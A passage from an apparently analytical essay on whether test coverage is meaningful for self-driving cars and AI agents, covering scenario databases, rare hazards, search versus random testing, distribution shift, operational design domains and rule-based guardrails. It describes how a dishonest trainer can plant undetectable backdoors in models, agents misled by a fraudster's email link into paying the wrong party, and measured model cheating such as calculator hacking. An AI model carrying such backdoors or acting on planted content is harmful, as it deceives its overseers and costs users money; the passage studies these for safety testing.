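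A category can also count as covered before it has been tested thoroughly. One recorded cut-in is enough to cover "another car cuts in", but the car with slow software from the earlier example has trouble only above 30 m/s. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argued in 2021 that testing with recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that every new system needs new test cases. A recording that is difficult for one car can be easy for another that keeps a larger distance. The search programs from the previous section can help by looking for the cases within a category that are difficult for a particular car.

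### Covering the domain or covering the recordings

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, separate two questions that a single coverage figure can mix up. One is whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain. The other is whether they cover everything relevant in the recorded driving. A database could contain every kind of weather in the domain and still leave out half of what happened on the recorded drives. It could also describe those drives perfectly when all of them took place in sunshine.

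They also used highD, treating each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car. For the domain, they defined 10 scenario categories and 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left", which makes 180 pairs of a category and a tag. Their measure asks for at least n scenarios for each pair:

coverage(n) = (1 / 180n) Σ min(n, N),

where N is the number of scenarios found for a pair and the sum runs over all 180 pairs. The minimum prevents a very common pair from making up for a missing one. With n = 10 the coverage was 100%, and with larger n it eventually fell because some pairs were rare. For example, only 12 scenarios combined a lane change by the automated car in front of another vehicle with a surrounding vehicle moving to the right.

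Only about 75% of the recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, there was either no other vehicle nearby or none that fitted the ten descriptions. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100%. Replacing all the categories with "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would do the same, but those two categories would be uninformative. Falsely detected scenarios also raise the figure.

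Scoring well on both questions is hard because describing every recorded moment usefully takes many categories, including rare ones, and the rare ones are unlikely to occur with every tag. De Gelder and colleagues add that a car has to be safe in the conditions it actually meets, which may differ from those in its declared domain. They leave measuring the overlap to future research.

### How companies decide

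Interviews with people who test these cars suggest that industry has not solved the problem either. For Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries described their work in conversations of about an hour. The researchers identified 13 challenges, which they sorted into four groups:

- whether the scenarios are adequate
- whether simulations and development versions behave like the deployed car
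- whether the tests run reliably and allow engineers to find the cause of a failure
- whether the evidence justifies a release

The first group includes incomplete coverage. Companies can keep adding scenarios from road data or scenario generators, but the practitioners knew of no reliable way to tell when a collection is comprehensive and realistic enough. One of them warned that optimisation can produce scenarios unlike real driving.

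Companies combine several criteria to decide when to stop testing. They look at requirements, coverage figures and certification tests, and some wait until the car has driven a certain distance without surprises. Experienced engineers judge unclear cases, and time and money limit the number of tests. This account comes from nine people, seven of whom the researchers recruited through existing contacts, so it can't represent the whole industry. But de Gelder and colleagues, who work on coverage measures, also leave open what level of coverage would be appropriate.

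### Many rare hazards

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, doubt that testing before release is always enough. ISO 21448 provides for improvements after release but presumes that developers have already reduced the risk to an acceptable level by then. Koopman and Widen argue that this may be impossible if the hazards are heavy-tailed, meaning that there are a great many, each very rare.

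Suppose two cars each meet a hazard they cannot handle once every 10,000 miles on average. For the first car, it is always the same hazard. The second car has 10,000 different ones, each of which turns up about once every 100 million miles. In a million miles of testing, each car fails about 100 times. The first car's engineers see the same problem every time, and once they fix it the car is safe. The second car's engineers see about 100 different problems. If they fix them all, about 9,900 remain, and the car still meets one about every 10,100 miles.

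Repairs would go further if many of the 10,000 hazards had a common cause. Koopman and Widen do not measure how hazards are distributed, so their argument is conditional. The simulated traffic of Schallau and colleagues did have a long tail. In one of their classifications, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained three quarters of the segments. This supports the argument only weakly, because a rare situation is not necessarily dangerous.

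Real incidents show that a category can easily hide an unusual hazard. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed an articulated bus, tracked the front half, ignored the rear half and drove into it. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) checks driving data against a list of 95 conflict types from a study of human drivers. A dataset could cover all of the many rear-end conflicts in such a list without containing a single articulated bus.

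Events outside the domain can also affect the cars inside it. In another incident, a group of robotaxis stopped, reportedly because a concert elsewhere in the area had overloaded the mobile phone network. Even a detailed description of the street they were on would not have included the concert. Conditions can also change unexpectedly. If heavy rain starts on a day with a sunny forecast, a car designed for dry weather has to detect that it has left its domain and do something safe.

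Koopman and Widen prefer the approach of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. It allows developers to release a vehicle while still quite uncertain about the risk, but requires them to keep monitoring that risk through safety performance indicators. A company might, for example, track how often its cars brake hard for no apparent reason and investigate when the rate is higher than expected. Developers must also act on problems reported from the road. The drawback is that some hazards will first appear in public traffic, where they can hurt people.

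A car can be safe even with incomplete coverage, since the missing situations may be rare or the car may handle them well. Waymo's reported 95% reduction in serious crashes is possible even if there are many situations its engineers have never seen.

Driving is therefore a weaker model for agents than it first appears, because even a bounded domain doesn't guarantee full coverage. But it is still evidence against the view that coverage is meaningless when there are infinitely many situations. The 3/p calculation works without a total number of situations, as long as developers have a sample from the conditions in which the system will operate and a rule for assigning each situation to a category. They can then estimate how likely they are to have missed a category of a given frequency, though not whether the car is safe in the categories they have seen.

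## Why might coverage have no meaning for an agent?

Engineers testing a driving system can at least name the vehicle speeds and gaps they want to vary, but people testing an agent have to deal with free text, tools that other companies maintain, and fraudsters who want the agent to fail. Several arguments against coverage start from these facts. Some undermine only the coverage percentage, but others, if correct, would mean that searching for failures is no better than guessing.

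### Twenty tools and ten calls

Suppose an agent has 20 tools and makes ten calls in a run. Each call can use any of the tools, so there are 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10 trillion. Trying each sequence once, at one test per second, would take about 325,000 years. A million tests would cover one ten-millionth of the sequences.

This calculation counts only the names of the tools, not what the agent passes to them, such as an account number and an amount, or what they return. Free text adds far more possibilities. A 50-word email using a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰ possible word sequences. Most of them are nonsense, but the next email can be longer, up to the limit of what the model can read. A developer who restricts the agent to five tools and four calls reduces the possible sequences of tools to 625, but this does not reduce the number of possible texts.

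So any set of tests that a developer can run covers practically none of the possible situations by count. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a similar reason for not using PRISM, a program that proves properties of systems with random behaviour. PRISM needs an explicit model of the system's states, and an agent has effectively infinitely many because it works in natural language.

This argument is correct, but it would also rule out coverage for the pedestrian crossing, with its infinitely many speeds. Testers of agents can get around the problem as engineers do there, either by dividing all situations into a finite number of classes (a partition) or by using a probability distribution and asking how much of the total probability their tests account for.

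### The same tests with five different percentages

Partitions are a problem because somebody has to choose them. Bhardwaj proposes measuring five things at once: the tools an agent has used, the decision paths it has taken, the states it has reached, the boundary cases it has met and the models it has run on. Under this proposal, a tool counts as covered after one trivial call.

The choice can change the result even more for an agent than it did for simulated city driving. Suppose testers write 100 tests for the agent with 20 tools and spread the tests evenly over eight risk categories, such as leaked data and lost money. In each test the agent makes ten calls. To keep the calculation simple, assume every call goes to a randomly chosen tool.

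| What the testers count | Number in total | Share covered by the 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | 8 | 100% |
| Tools | 20 | 100% |
| Pairs of successive calls | 400 | about 89% |
| Triples of successive calls | 8,000 | about 10% |
| Orders of all ten calls | about 10¹³ | 0.000000001% |

The developer could advertise the first figure and a critic could quote the last, and both would be accurate. The figures for pairs and triples would be lower in practice because agents tend to use their tools in a few familiar orders.

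Situations in the same risk category can have different outcomes, just as cut-ins at different speeds can. Chen and colleagues point out that, even with the same environment and tools, an ambiguous tool parameter or conflicting instructions can be enough to make an agent act unsafely when it would otherwise have asked for confirmation. If an agent fails in 10% of the situations in a category, twelve randomly chosen tests from that category have a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of all passing, and the category would still count as covered.

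Developers have not agreed on a better partition. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough. Practitioners sample trajectories, group similar user queries, collect edge cases or set an acceptable failure rate. Each project does this differently, so it is hard to compare the testing of two agents.

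Some parts of an agent suit coverage better than others. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the harness, the ordinary program code around the language model that reads its output and carries out its tool calls. At some points, this code branches depending on what the model has written. Existing tests did best at the branch points that handle tool calls, probably because testers can work from the list of tools and the format of their arguments. They did worse where the code depends on freely written content. But even of the 165 branch points for tool calls, the tests exercised every outcome at only 63 and no outcome at 64.

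### Weighing situations by probability

A probability distribution offers a natural total, because all the probabilities add up to 1. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, use this for a single request to a single agent. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so a program can multiply these values to get the probability of a whole trajectory. Their program, BOA, follows the possible continuations as a tree and drops those that fall too far below the likelihood of a typical trajectory of the same length. A judge labels the rest. The resulting safety score is

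S = (probability of the safe trajectories) / (probability of all trajectories above the limit).

For example, if the safe trajectories above the limit have a total probability of 38% and the unsafe ones 2%, the score is 38/40, or 95%. The score excludes the other 60% of the probability, so even a score of 100% doesn't rule out unsafe trajectories that are individually very unlikely. The calculation also treats the environment's response to each tool call as fixed.

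A tester who wants a figure for all requests must also choose a distribution of requests, and this choice can matter as much as the choice of a partition. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often language models generate at least 20,000 tokens in response to a prompt. They built random 40-token prompts from a language model's vocabulary, and the choice of that model determined which prompts were likely. Nemotron Nano 9B, one of the models they tested, reached 20,000 tokens in 54.5% of cases when the prompts came from its own vocabulary, but in only 0.93% when they came from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues conclude that using another distribution of prompts "changes the quantity being measured", so a model has no single failure rate independent of that distribution.

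Comparisons between models may be more robust than the rates themselves. The same experiments tested two newer models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, with two sets of prompts. Qwen ran on 55 times as often as Nemotron with one set and 13 times as often with the other. But this is only one pair of models, and the prompts were random strings of tokens. Eshra and colleagues do not offer their figures as estimates for real use.

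### When a near miss gives no hint

In the search for dangerous cut-ins, the program could use the time to collision to decide which direction to search. But an agent pays either the right supplier or the wrong one, and a tester who sees a correct payment cannot tell how close it was to going wrong. If changing one word can flip the result, the result in one situation may not help predict the result in a similar one. Chen and colleagues add that two unsafe cases with similar meanings need not result from the same underlying weakness.

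Testers can recover some of the missing information by looking at more than the final result. Because agents behave partly at random, repeating a test gives a rate. If an agent leaks a file in 3 of 20 runs with one email and in none with another, testers have a reason to continue the search from the first email, although such small numbers can mislead. *VeriGrey* (2026) records which tools the agent calls and in what order, and its search program uses these sequences to choose which test to vary next. BOA's judge scores unfinished trajectories on a continuous scale, so that the program can examine the worrying ones more closely.

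Testers can also measure whether similar wording leads to similar results. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method for prompts that people want to make more accurate. A program converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates the distance d between every two prompts. For all pairs at roughly the same distance, it then computes

γ(d) = average of (aᵢ − aⱼ)² / 2,

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the scores of the two prompts. A safety tester could use failure rates as the scores. If γ is small for close pairs and grows with distance, a search can learn from neighbouring cases. If it is equally large at all distances, neighbours tell the search nothing, at least by this measure of distance.

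### The no-free-lunch theorem

A well-known theorem describes what would happen if no measure of any kind gave a hint. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of points to search and a finite set of possible costs. A cost function f assigns a cost to every point. In a safety test, the points would be situations, and the cost could be 0 for an unsafe result and 1 for a safe one. The theorem concerns any two search algorithms, a₁ and a₂, that have each tested m different points:

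Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂).

Here d is the sequence of costs that the algorithm has observed, and both sums run over every possible cost function. Averaged over all these functions, the two algorithms are equally likely to observe any given sequence, so they have the same average performance by any measure that depends only on the observed costs. This is true even if one of the algorithms picks its points at random.

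For example, an agent might face four situations, numbered 1 to 4, and behave unsafely in exactly two of them, which could be any of six pairs. One search program tests the situations in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and another in the order 2, 3, 1, 4. Averaged over the six pairs, both programs need 1.67 tests to find the first failure, and so does a program that chooses at random.

If the two unsafe situations are always neighbours, only the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 remain. The program that starts with situation 2 now needs 1.33 tests on average, while the one that starts with situation 1 needs 2. The theorem no longer applies because the average leaves out the pairs in which the unsafe situations are not neighbours.

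If every function in a class is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the class is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives another function in the class. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley established this condition, and Igel and Toussaint discuss it in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. The six pairs meet the condition, but the three neighbouring pairs do not.

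Real driving systems also fail this condition. If a car crashes whenever the gap is below 20 metres, shuffling the outcomes across distances could produce a car that crashes at 14, 37 and 52 metres but brakes safely at every distance in between, which no engineer expects. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint write that classes closed under permutation are a negligible share of all possible classes, and that practical problems are unlikely to belong to one.

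The structure can also be non-geometric. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) gives the example of costs that are sums of terms, each depending on only two variables. This class is not closed under permutation either. A rough equivalent for an agent would be failures that arise from pairs of conditions, such as a second email thread together with a tool that returns links from the whole mailbox. A search could then try pairs of conditions instead of whole mailboxes.

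However, structure in the failures doesn't by itself make a particular search program good. Wolpert and Macready stress that people must know the structure and build it into the algorithm. For example, the program that started with situation 1 did worse than random choice when the failures were neighbouring. A search tool that assumes the wrong structure can waste its tests in the same way. The theorem therefore doesn't show that search must fail for agents, but it does mean that people who claim their tool beats random testing must provide the evidence.

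### Users, tools and attackers change

A coverage figure that weights situations by probability goes out of date when those probabilities change. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* assumes that the system and its environment are fixed, so only outside disturbances vary. For many agents, both change. Bhardwaj describes a customer support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right department on Monday but 71% by Wednesday, after the language model's provider updates the model without notice.

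Retesting after every change can be expensive. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. A single check of 50 scenarios would then take 5,000 runs and cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per complex run. In his experiments, a statistical procedure that stops testing once the evidence is clear reduced the number of runs by 78%.

The agent also changes its own surroundings. When it answers an email, its answer may prompt a reply. A new version that writes shorter emails may receive more follow-up questions, and the old version's records contain no examples of these. Attackers also adapt. Once a company has blocked one kind of fraudulent invoice, fraudsters have a reason to try another, so last month's frequencies can be a poor guide to next month's.

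Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how badly a test can mislead when the distribution changes. Suppose a trigger always causes a failure and occurs in a share ε of test inputs but a larger share δ of real ones. After m random tests, the average error of any estimate of the real failure rate is, in the worst case, at least

(δ/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If the trigger occurs in one in a million test inputs but one in 100 real inputs, a tester who draws 100,000 test inputs has a 90% chance of never seeing it. The formula gives an error of at least 0.23 percentage points, although the true failure rate may be 1%. More calculation does not help, because the tests almost never contain the relevant cases.

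Researchers at OpenAI have measured how much distributions change in practice for ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user and had a new model write the next response. Another model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They argue that, with a representative sample of conversations, coverage depends largely on having enough conversations and a judge that notices the misbehaviour.

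Across three releases and 20 categories, the rates in such forecasts had a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, with the models' actual rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a type of cheating called calculator hacking. The rate in the simulation was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as in how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked. Engineers can work on those differences. To separate the causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 respond again in conversations from its own release. They estimate that if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

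This is good evidence that past traffic can be a usable guide to future traffic, but it comes from an easier case than that of an agent with access to a company's accounts. The forecasts covered ChatGPT conversations and left out traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each simulation contained only one new response, so it could not show how a user and a model adapt to each other over a long exchange. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. For GPT-5.4, forecasts that assumed each rate would stay the same were about as good overall as those from the simulations.

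Showing that an agent can fail depends much less on a stable distribution of situations than estimating how often it will fail. If a search finds an email that makes the agent pay a fraudster, the developers can fix the weakness without knowing how often such emails arrive. But they need to know whether the situation could plausibly occur and whether the current version still fails.

### Triggers that no test can find

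A dishonest trainer can hide a failure from every practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that only the holder of a secret key can use. A customer who pays the company learns how to change a few digits in an application so that the model approves the loan.

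Their first construction relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check one. The trainer adds a signature checker to an ordinary model, and from then on the altered model does the following:

1. It treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
2. If the signature is invalid, it returns the ordinary model's answer.
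3. If the signature is valid, it returns whatever answer the trainer has chosen.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. If they do, a trainer can plant such a backdoor with any training procedure, and no efficient program without the key can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

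Someone who inspects the model might still notice the signature checker. A second theorem addresses inspection for a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. Even someone with all the weights and the training data then has no efficient way to tell the altered network from an honestly trained one, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers think. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for a one-layer network of the more common ReLU type, under a different assumption.

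Neither theorem is about language models that act through tools. The signature trick would plausibly work for an agent too, since it hardly depends on what the rest of the model does. But both theorems assume a malicious trainer. They don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable triggers, or that every planted trigger is undetectable. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, for example, a tester might try it.

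Proving that an agent has no unsafe situations left would require ruling out a planted backdoor, and this result shows that testing cannot do that unless the trainer is trustworthy. Ordinary failures are easier to find. The agent that paid through the wrong link failed with only a second thread added to the mailbox, and a search can find that situation without a backdoor key. The inputs that trigger an undetectable backdoor must also be extremely rare in normal data, because otherwise simple accuracy tests would expose them. A backdoor therefore does not make ordinary failures harder to find.

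In some cases developers can disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input disables a backdoor if it relies on changes that are small compared with the alterations. But a trainer who knows the size of the alterations can design the backdoor to use larger changes.

Srivastava asks whether a clever search could find triggers scattered at random. In his construction, a function makes each input a trigger with probability ε. Earlier test results give no information about the next one, so any strategy with m tests finds a trigger with a probability of at most mε. If one input in a million is a trigger, 10,000 tests have at most a 1% chance of finding one, and blind sampling does practically as well as any other strategy. But Srivastava also shows that, on average, such triggers are just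 as rare in use as in testing. Someone would need secret information about where the triggers are to make them common in use and still hide them from testers.

### A percentage or a search

Without a total count of the situations an agent may face, no one can say what share of them has been tested. A percentage of something smaller, such as risk categories or pairs of tool calls, is still meaningful if the developer says what it is a percentage of. The reader can then ask whether situations in the same class lead to similar behavior. A percentage of the probability also needs a date and a description of the users, because new tools, new attackers or an updated model can make it obsolete.

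None of this would stop a search program from finding failures. Search would be pointless if failures were scattered so irregularly that nothing measured in one test, such as its wording or tool calls, helped choose the next. It would also be pointless against a trigger that needs a secret key, but someone has to plant such a trigger. A tester can check how irregular ordinary failures are by giving a search program and a random sampler the same number of tests and comparing how many different failures each one finds.

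## Can an agent be given an operating domain of its own?

Developers who cannot list every situation an agent may face could limit where it works, as engineers do when they restrict a car to dry motorways. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes setting such limits, known as an operational design domain (ODD), for AI systems in general. She argues that assessing a general-purpose model as such is intractable, because it has too many applications and each brings its own risks. Aviation authorities avoid the same problem by certifying one aircraft design at a time.

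Khlaaf's original paper is dated 7 March 2023, although a copy appeared on a preprint server in June 2026. Trail of Bits, the security company that published it, announced it a week after the original date in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023). The paper is therefore older than most of today's agents, and its worked examples concern an image classifier, a driving system and people who label training data.

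### Five categories of risk

Khlaaf's ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system through which harm arises), protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. Assessors write one entry per hazard, with a field for each category. The middle column below simplifies one of her entries, and the right-hand column is an invented entry for the invoice agent that took its payment link from the wrong email.

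| Field | Skin cancer classifier | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Some groups are missing or rare in the training data | A second email thread contains a fraudster's link |
| Trigger event | A doctor uses the classifier on non-white skin | A user asks the agent to pay an invoice by email link |
| Application | Human health | Finance |
| People | End user | End user |
| Vector | Training data | Input data |
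| Protected characteristic | Race | None |
| Asset | Data | Money |
| Possible effect | The classifier misses a cancer or calls it benign | The company pays the fraudster |
| Risk index | 2B (critical, probable) | 3 (moderate loss), frequency unknown |

Assessors are supposed to go through all the categories and consider how they interact. Within a single application, the subcategories that Khlaaf suggests allow about 38,000 combinations of person, vector, characteristic and asset, which is a large but finite number to consider.

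A search program could do little with such a list, though, because someone would first have to turn its entries into variables. In a driving domain, "up to 130 km/h" gives testers a range to vary and the car a condition it can check, while "finance" provides neither. The entries resemble the functional scenarios of driving research, which describe a situation in words.

Khlaaf also leaves the likelihood of each hazard out of scope, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. For a general-purpose model, she requires a separate assessment for each intended use. This works better for a company that buys a model to do one job than for an agent whose users can ask for something nobody assessed. *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) also treats the ODD as a key to specifying AI systems, but concedes that testers struggle to define coverage of such large state spaces.

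### Checking the domain while the agent works

A declared domain is of little use if nothing stops the agent from leaving it. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three layers of checks in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Under its contract, each layer delivers its guarantee with a stated probability if its assumption holds. That guarantee is then the next layer's assumption.

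In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed and leave resting residents alone.

| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees | In the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised person made the request | The plan fits the request and breaks no policy or ethical rule | It rejects a route through a bathroom with cameras on |
| Operational | The user layer's guarantee | The robot stays inside its operating domain | It cancels the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
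| Functional | The operational layer's guarantee | The robot hits nobody, limits its force and corrects itself or stops after a violation | It makes the robot wait when a resident enters the corridor |

The operational layer also sets which tools the robot may use inside the domain, how independently it may act, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. These limits transfer easily to software. For example, an invoice agent might be allowed to pay known suppliers up to €1,000 by itself but need approval for everything else.

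Let U, O and F stand for the events that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. The probability of a safe run is then

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O),

where P(O | U) is the probability that the operational guarantee holds in runs where the user guarantee does. With the paper's illustrative values, this gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 86%. If developers know only how often each guarantee holds separately (95%, 90% and 92%), they have to allow for the possibility that no two layers ever fail in the same run. The three failure rates then add up to 23%, so at least 77% of runs are safe.

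Another of the paper's formulas is wrong. Bensalem and colleagues start from the 77%, add the probability that each pair of layers fails together (2% for each of three pairs) and call the resulting 83% a lower bound. It is an upper bound, because the sum counts runs in which all three layers fail as safe, so a developer who relied on the formula would overstate the system's safety. The paper's own exact calculation, with all three layers failing in 0.4% of runs, gives 82.6%. That 82.6% conflicts with the 86%, which the paper also calls exact. If the user and operational layers fail together in 2% of runs, P(O | U) is about 0.92, and the value of 0.94 would require them to fail together in 4.3%.

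The title's claim that three layers are structurally required rests on when information becomes available. A program can compare a plan with the caregiver's request before the robot looks at anything, but whether the corridor is clear depends on sensor data, and whether the robot collides with someone depends on how it moves. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either leaves something unchecked or "implicitly reconstructs" the three stages inside one component.

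That last clause makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because a single program that checks the plan, then the sensors, then the movement would count as three layers. It does follow that some checks have to wait for information, but the number three comes from having defined three kinds of safety. An invoice agent has no arm to control, so there is little for the functional layer to check. But the agent learns something new from every tool call, so one could argue on the same grounds for ten layers.

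The argument also requires a program to determine, before the agent observes anything, whether the plan is authorised, because physical actions are hard to undo. But an agent can usually read a mailbox without doing damage, so the check could come after it reads the emails and before it pays. That would still prevent a wrong payment, and would probably be better, since nobody can tell whether a link belongs to the right supplier without looking at the email.

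Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities are hard to estimate. Each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones, so standard statistics for independent samples do not apply. Several layers may also use the same language model, so an input that causes an error in one layer could cause errors in the others. Developers would have to measure the probabilities again after every model update.

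### Rules for an agent with a narrow job

Some checks need no probability. An airline can program its cancellation tool to refuse any request from a customer who does not own the ticket. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such checks symbolic guardrails and ask how much of an agent's policy these guardrails could enforce.

Whether an agent can be given its own operating domain depends on the type of agent. A domain-specific agent has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for them, such as a booking lookup. A general-purpose agent accepts an open-ended range of tasks and has broad tools, such as a browser or a command line. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, 55 for general-purpose agents and 25 for domain-specific ones. Only five, all for domain-specific agents, included checkable rules for the agent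 as a whole. Most of the others gave the agent no safety instructions and relied on its common sense.

Next, they took two of those five benchmarks and added a third, about medical records, for which language models wrote the policy. They excluded policy sentences that were not requirements on the agent's behaviour and judged by hand whether ordinary program code could enforce each of the rest.

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by rule | Share |
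|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Of the 93 requirements that code could enforce, 88 needed only simple checks, most of which compared a tool call's arguments with a database. The other five needed code that enforces the order of tool calls or tracks where information flows. The requirements that code could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and phrases that need interpretation, such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation.

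The 74% figure covers only policies that somebody had already written as rules. Hong and colleagues picked the first two benchmarks for that reason and asked for verifiable rules when generating part of the medical policy. A policy such as "do nothing unsafe" would score zero. The average also depends on which policies are included, since the two written by people reach 86% together. For the medical assistant, the researchers built checks for only 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units.

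They then ran the agents with and without the checks. Without them, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% of customer service tasks, 21% of in-car tasks and 23% of medical tasks, even though its instructions contained the rules. With the checks, the rate was zero by construction. The agents also completed at least as many tasks:

| Agent (GPT-5) | Tasks completed without checks | With checks |
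|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 68% | 70% |
| In-car voice assistant | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records assistant | 59% | 67% |

The difference in customer service could easily be chance. The other differences may have arisen because a blocked call returns an error message and the agent then tries something else. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may break fewer rules.

Such a check can shrink the space of unsafe situations without any search. It stops every cancellation of someone else's ticket, however the customer words the request, even in situations no tester would have thought of. But someone has to know the rule in advance and write it correctly.

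### Finding the domain by testing

Sometimes nobody knows where a system works well, for instance because its developer won't reveal the training data. Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025), in *AutoODD*, try to find the boundaries by experiment. People first choose some categories and a list of keywords for each. A language model then acts as the tester:

1. It picks one keyword from each category, such as "twilight", "overcast" and "heavy rain".
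2. A program turns the description into an input for the system, such as an image, and records whether the system fails.
3. Another program converts the description into an embedding, a short list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
4. As in Bayesian optimisation, a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, predicts the results of untested cases. There is one such model per category.
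5. The language model picks the next test. In a fixed share of the steps, the program overrides it and runs a case that the statistical model recommends.

The first experiment used a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits in ten colours, giving 100 combinations of digit and colour. The researchers planted failures by removing every 7, everything in cyan, or ten random combinations from the training data. Random testing needs about 92 tests on average to find all ten failures. AutoODD found the missing digit and the missing colour much faster than the random combinations. After a few failures in cyan, a tester can easily guess that the other cyan digits will fail too.

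The second experiment, which had no planted failures, tested AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. Time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather could be combined in 1,440 ways. The search found failures faster when the overrides used the statistical model than when they picked random cases, and it found many fewer without any overrides. Giving the language model direct access to the statistical model's estimates worked worse than the overrides, partly because the language model sometimes repeated tests.

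Martin and colleagues say that AutoODD guarantees coverage of the input space as long as it uses overrides. The input space here can only mean the 1,440 combinations, because people chose the categories and keywords, and it would not include a failure caused by a dirty lens. An agent would need a version without a fixed vocabulary, which the researchers leave to future work.

The method also relies on similar descriptions having similar results. In a common form of the Gaussian process, the assumed correlation between the results of two tests at distance d is

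exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. With ℓ = 1, two descriptions at a distance of 0.5 have a correlation of 0.88, so one result says a lot about the other. At a distance of 3 the correlation is 0.01.

The digit experiment gives a reason to doubt this assumption. AutoODD found the missing colour faster than the missing digit, which Martin and colleagues attribute to the digits' embeddings being closer together than the colours'. But the network had seen plenty of 8s and no 7s, so it behaved very differently on the two, however close their embeddings were. Martin and colleagues suggest rescaling the distances, which would help with digits and colours but cannot help when the embedding puts the wrong texts next to each other.

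On such a map for an invoice agent, "pay Nordic Paper" and "pay Nordic Papers" would probably be neighbours, even if one payee is a fraudster. An invoice in Finnish and one in English might be far apart yet lead to the same mistake. Before trusting the map, testers could compute γ(d) from *SAGE* to check whether neighbouring texts have similar failure rates. They would also have to repeat each test because, contrary to what AutoODD's tester assumes, the same test may give different results.

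Fitting a separate model for each category also makes combinations harder to learn. If an agent fails only when there are two email threads and the tool returns links from the whole mailbox, neither condition looks especially dangerous by itself. This may partly explain why the random pairs of digit and colour were so hard to find.

### One invoice agent with two sets of tools

Suppose a company has 200 unpaid invoices from 30 approved suppliers. Its agent has four tools, which let it find an invoice, read it, pay an approved supplier and ask the user a question. Only a person can change the list of approved suppliers. A second agent does the same job with a browser and a shell (a program that runs typed commands).

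| Dimension | Four tools, fixed payees | Browser and shell |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Four kinds, with known arguments | Any command, any button on any website |
| Recipients of money | 30 suppliers | Anyone whom a website lets the agent pay |
| Amount | Up to a limit in the payment tool | Up to whatever the accounts allow |
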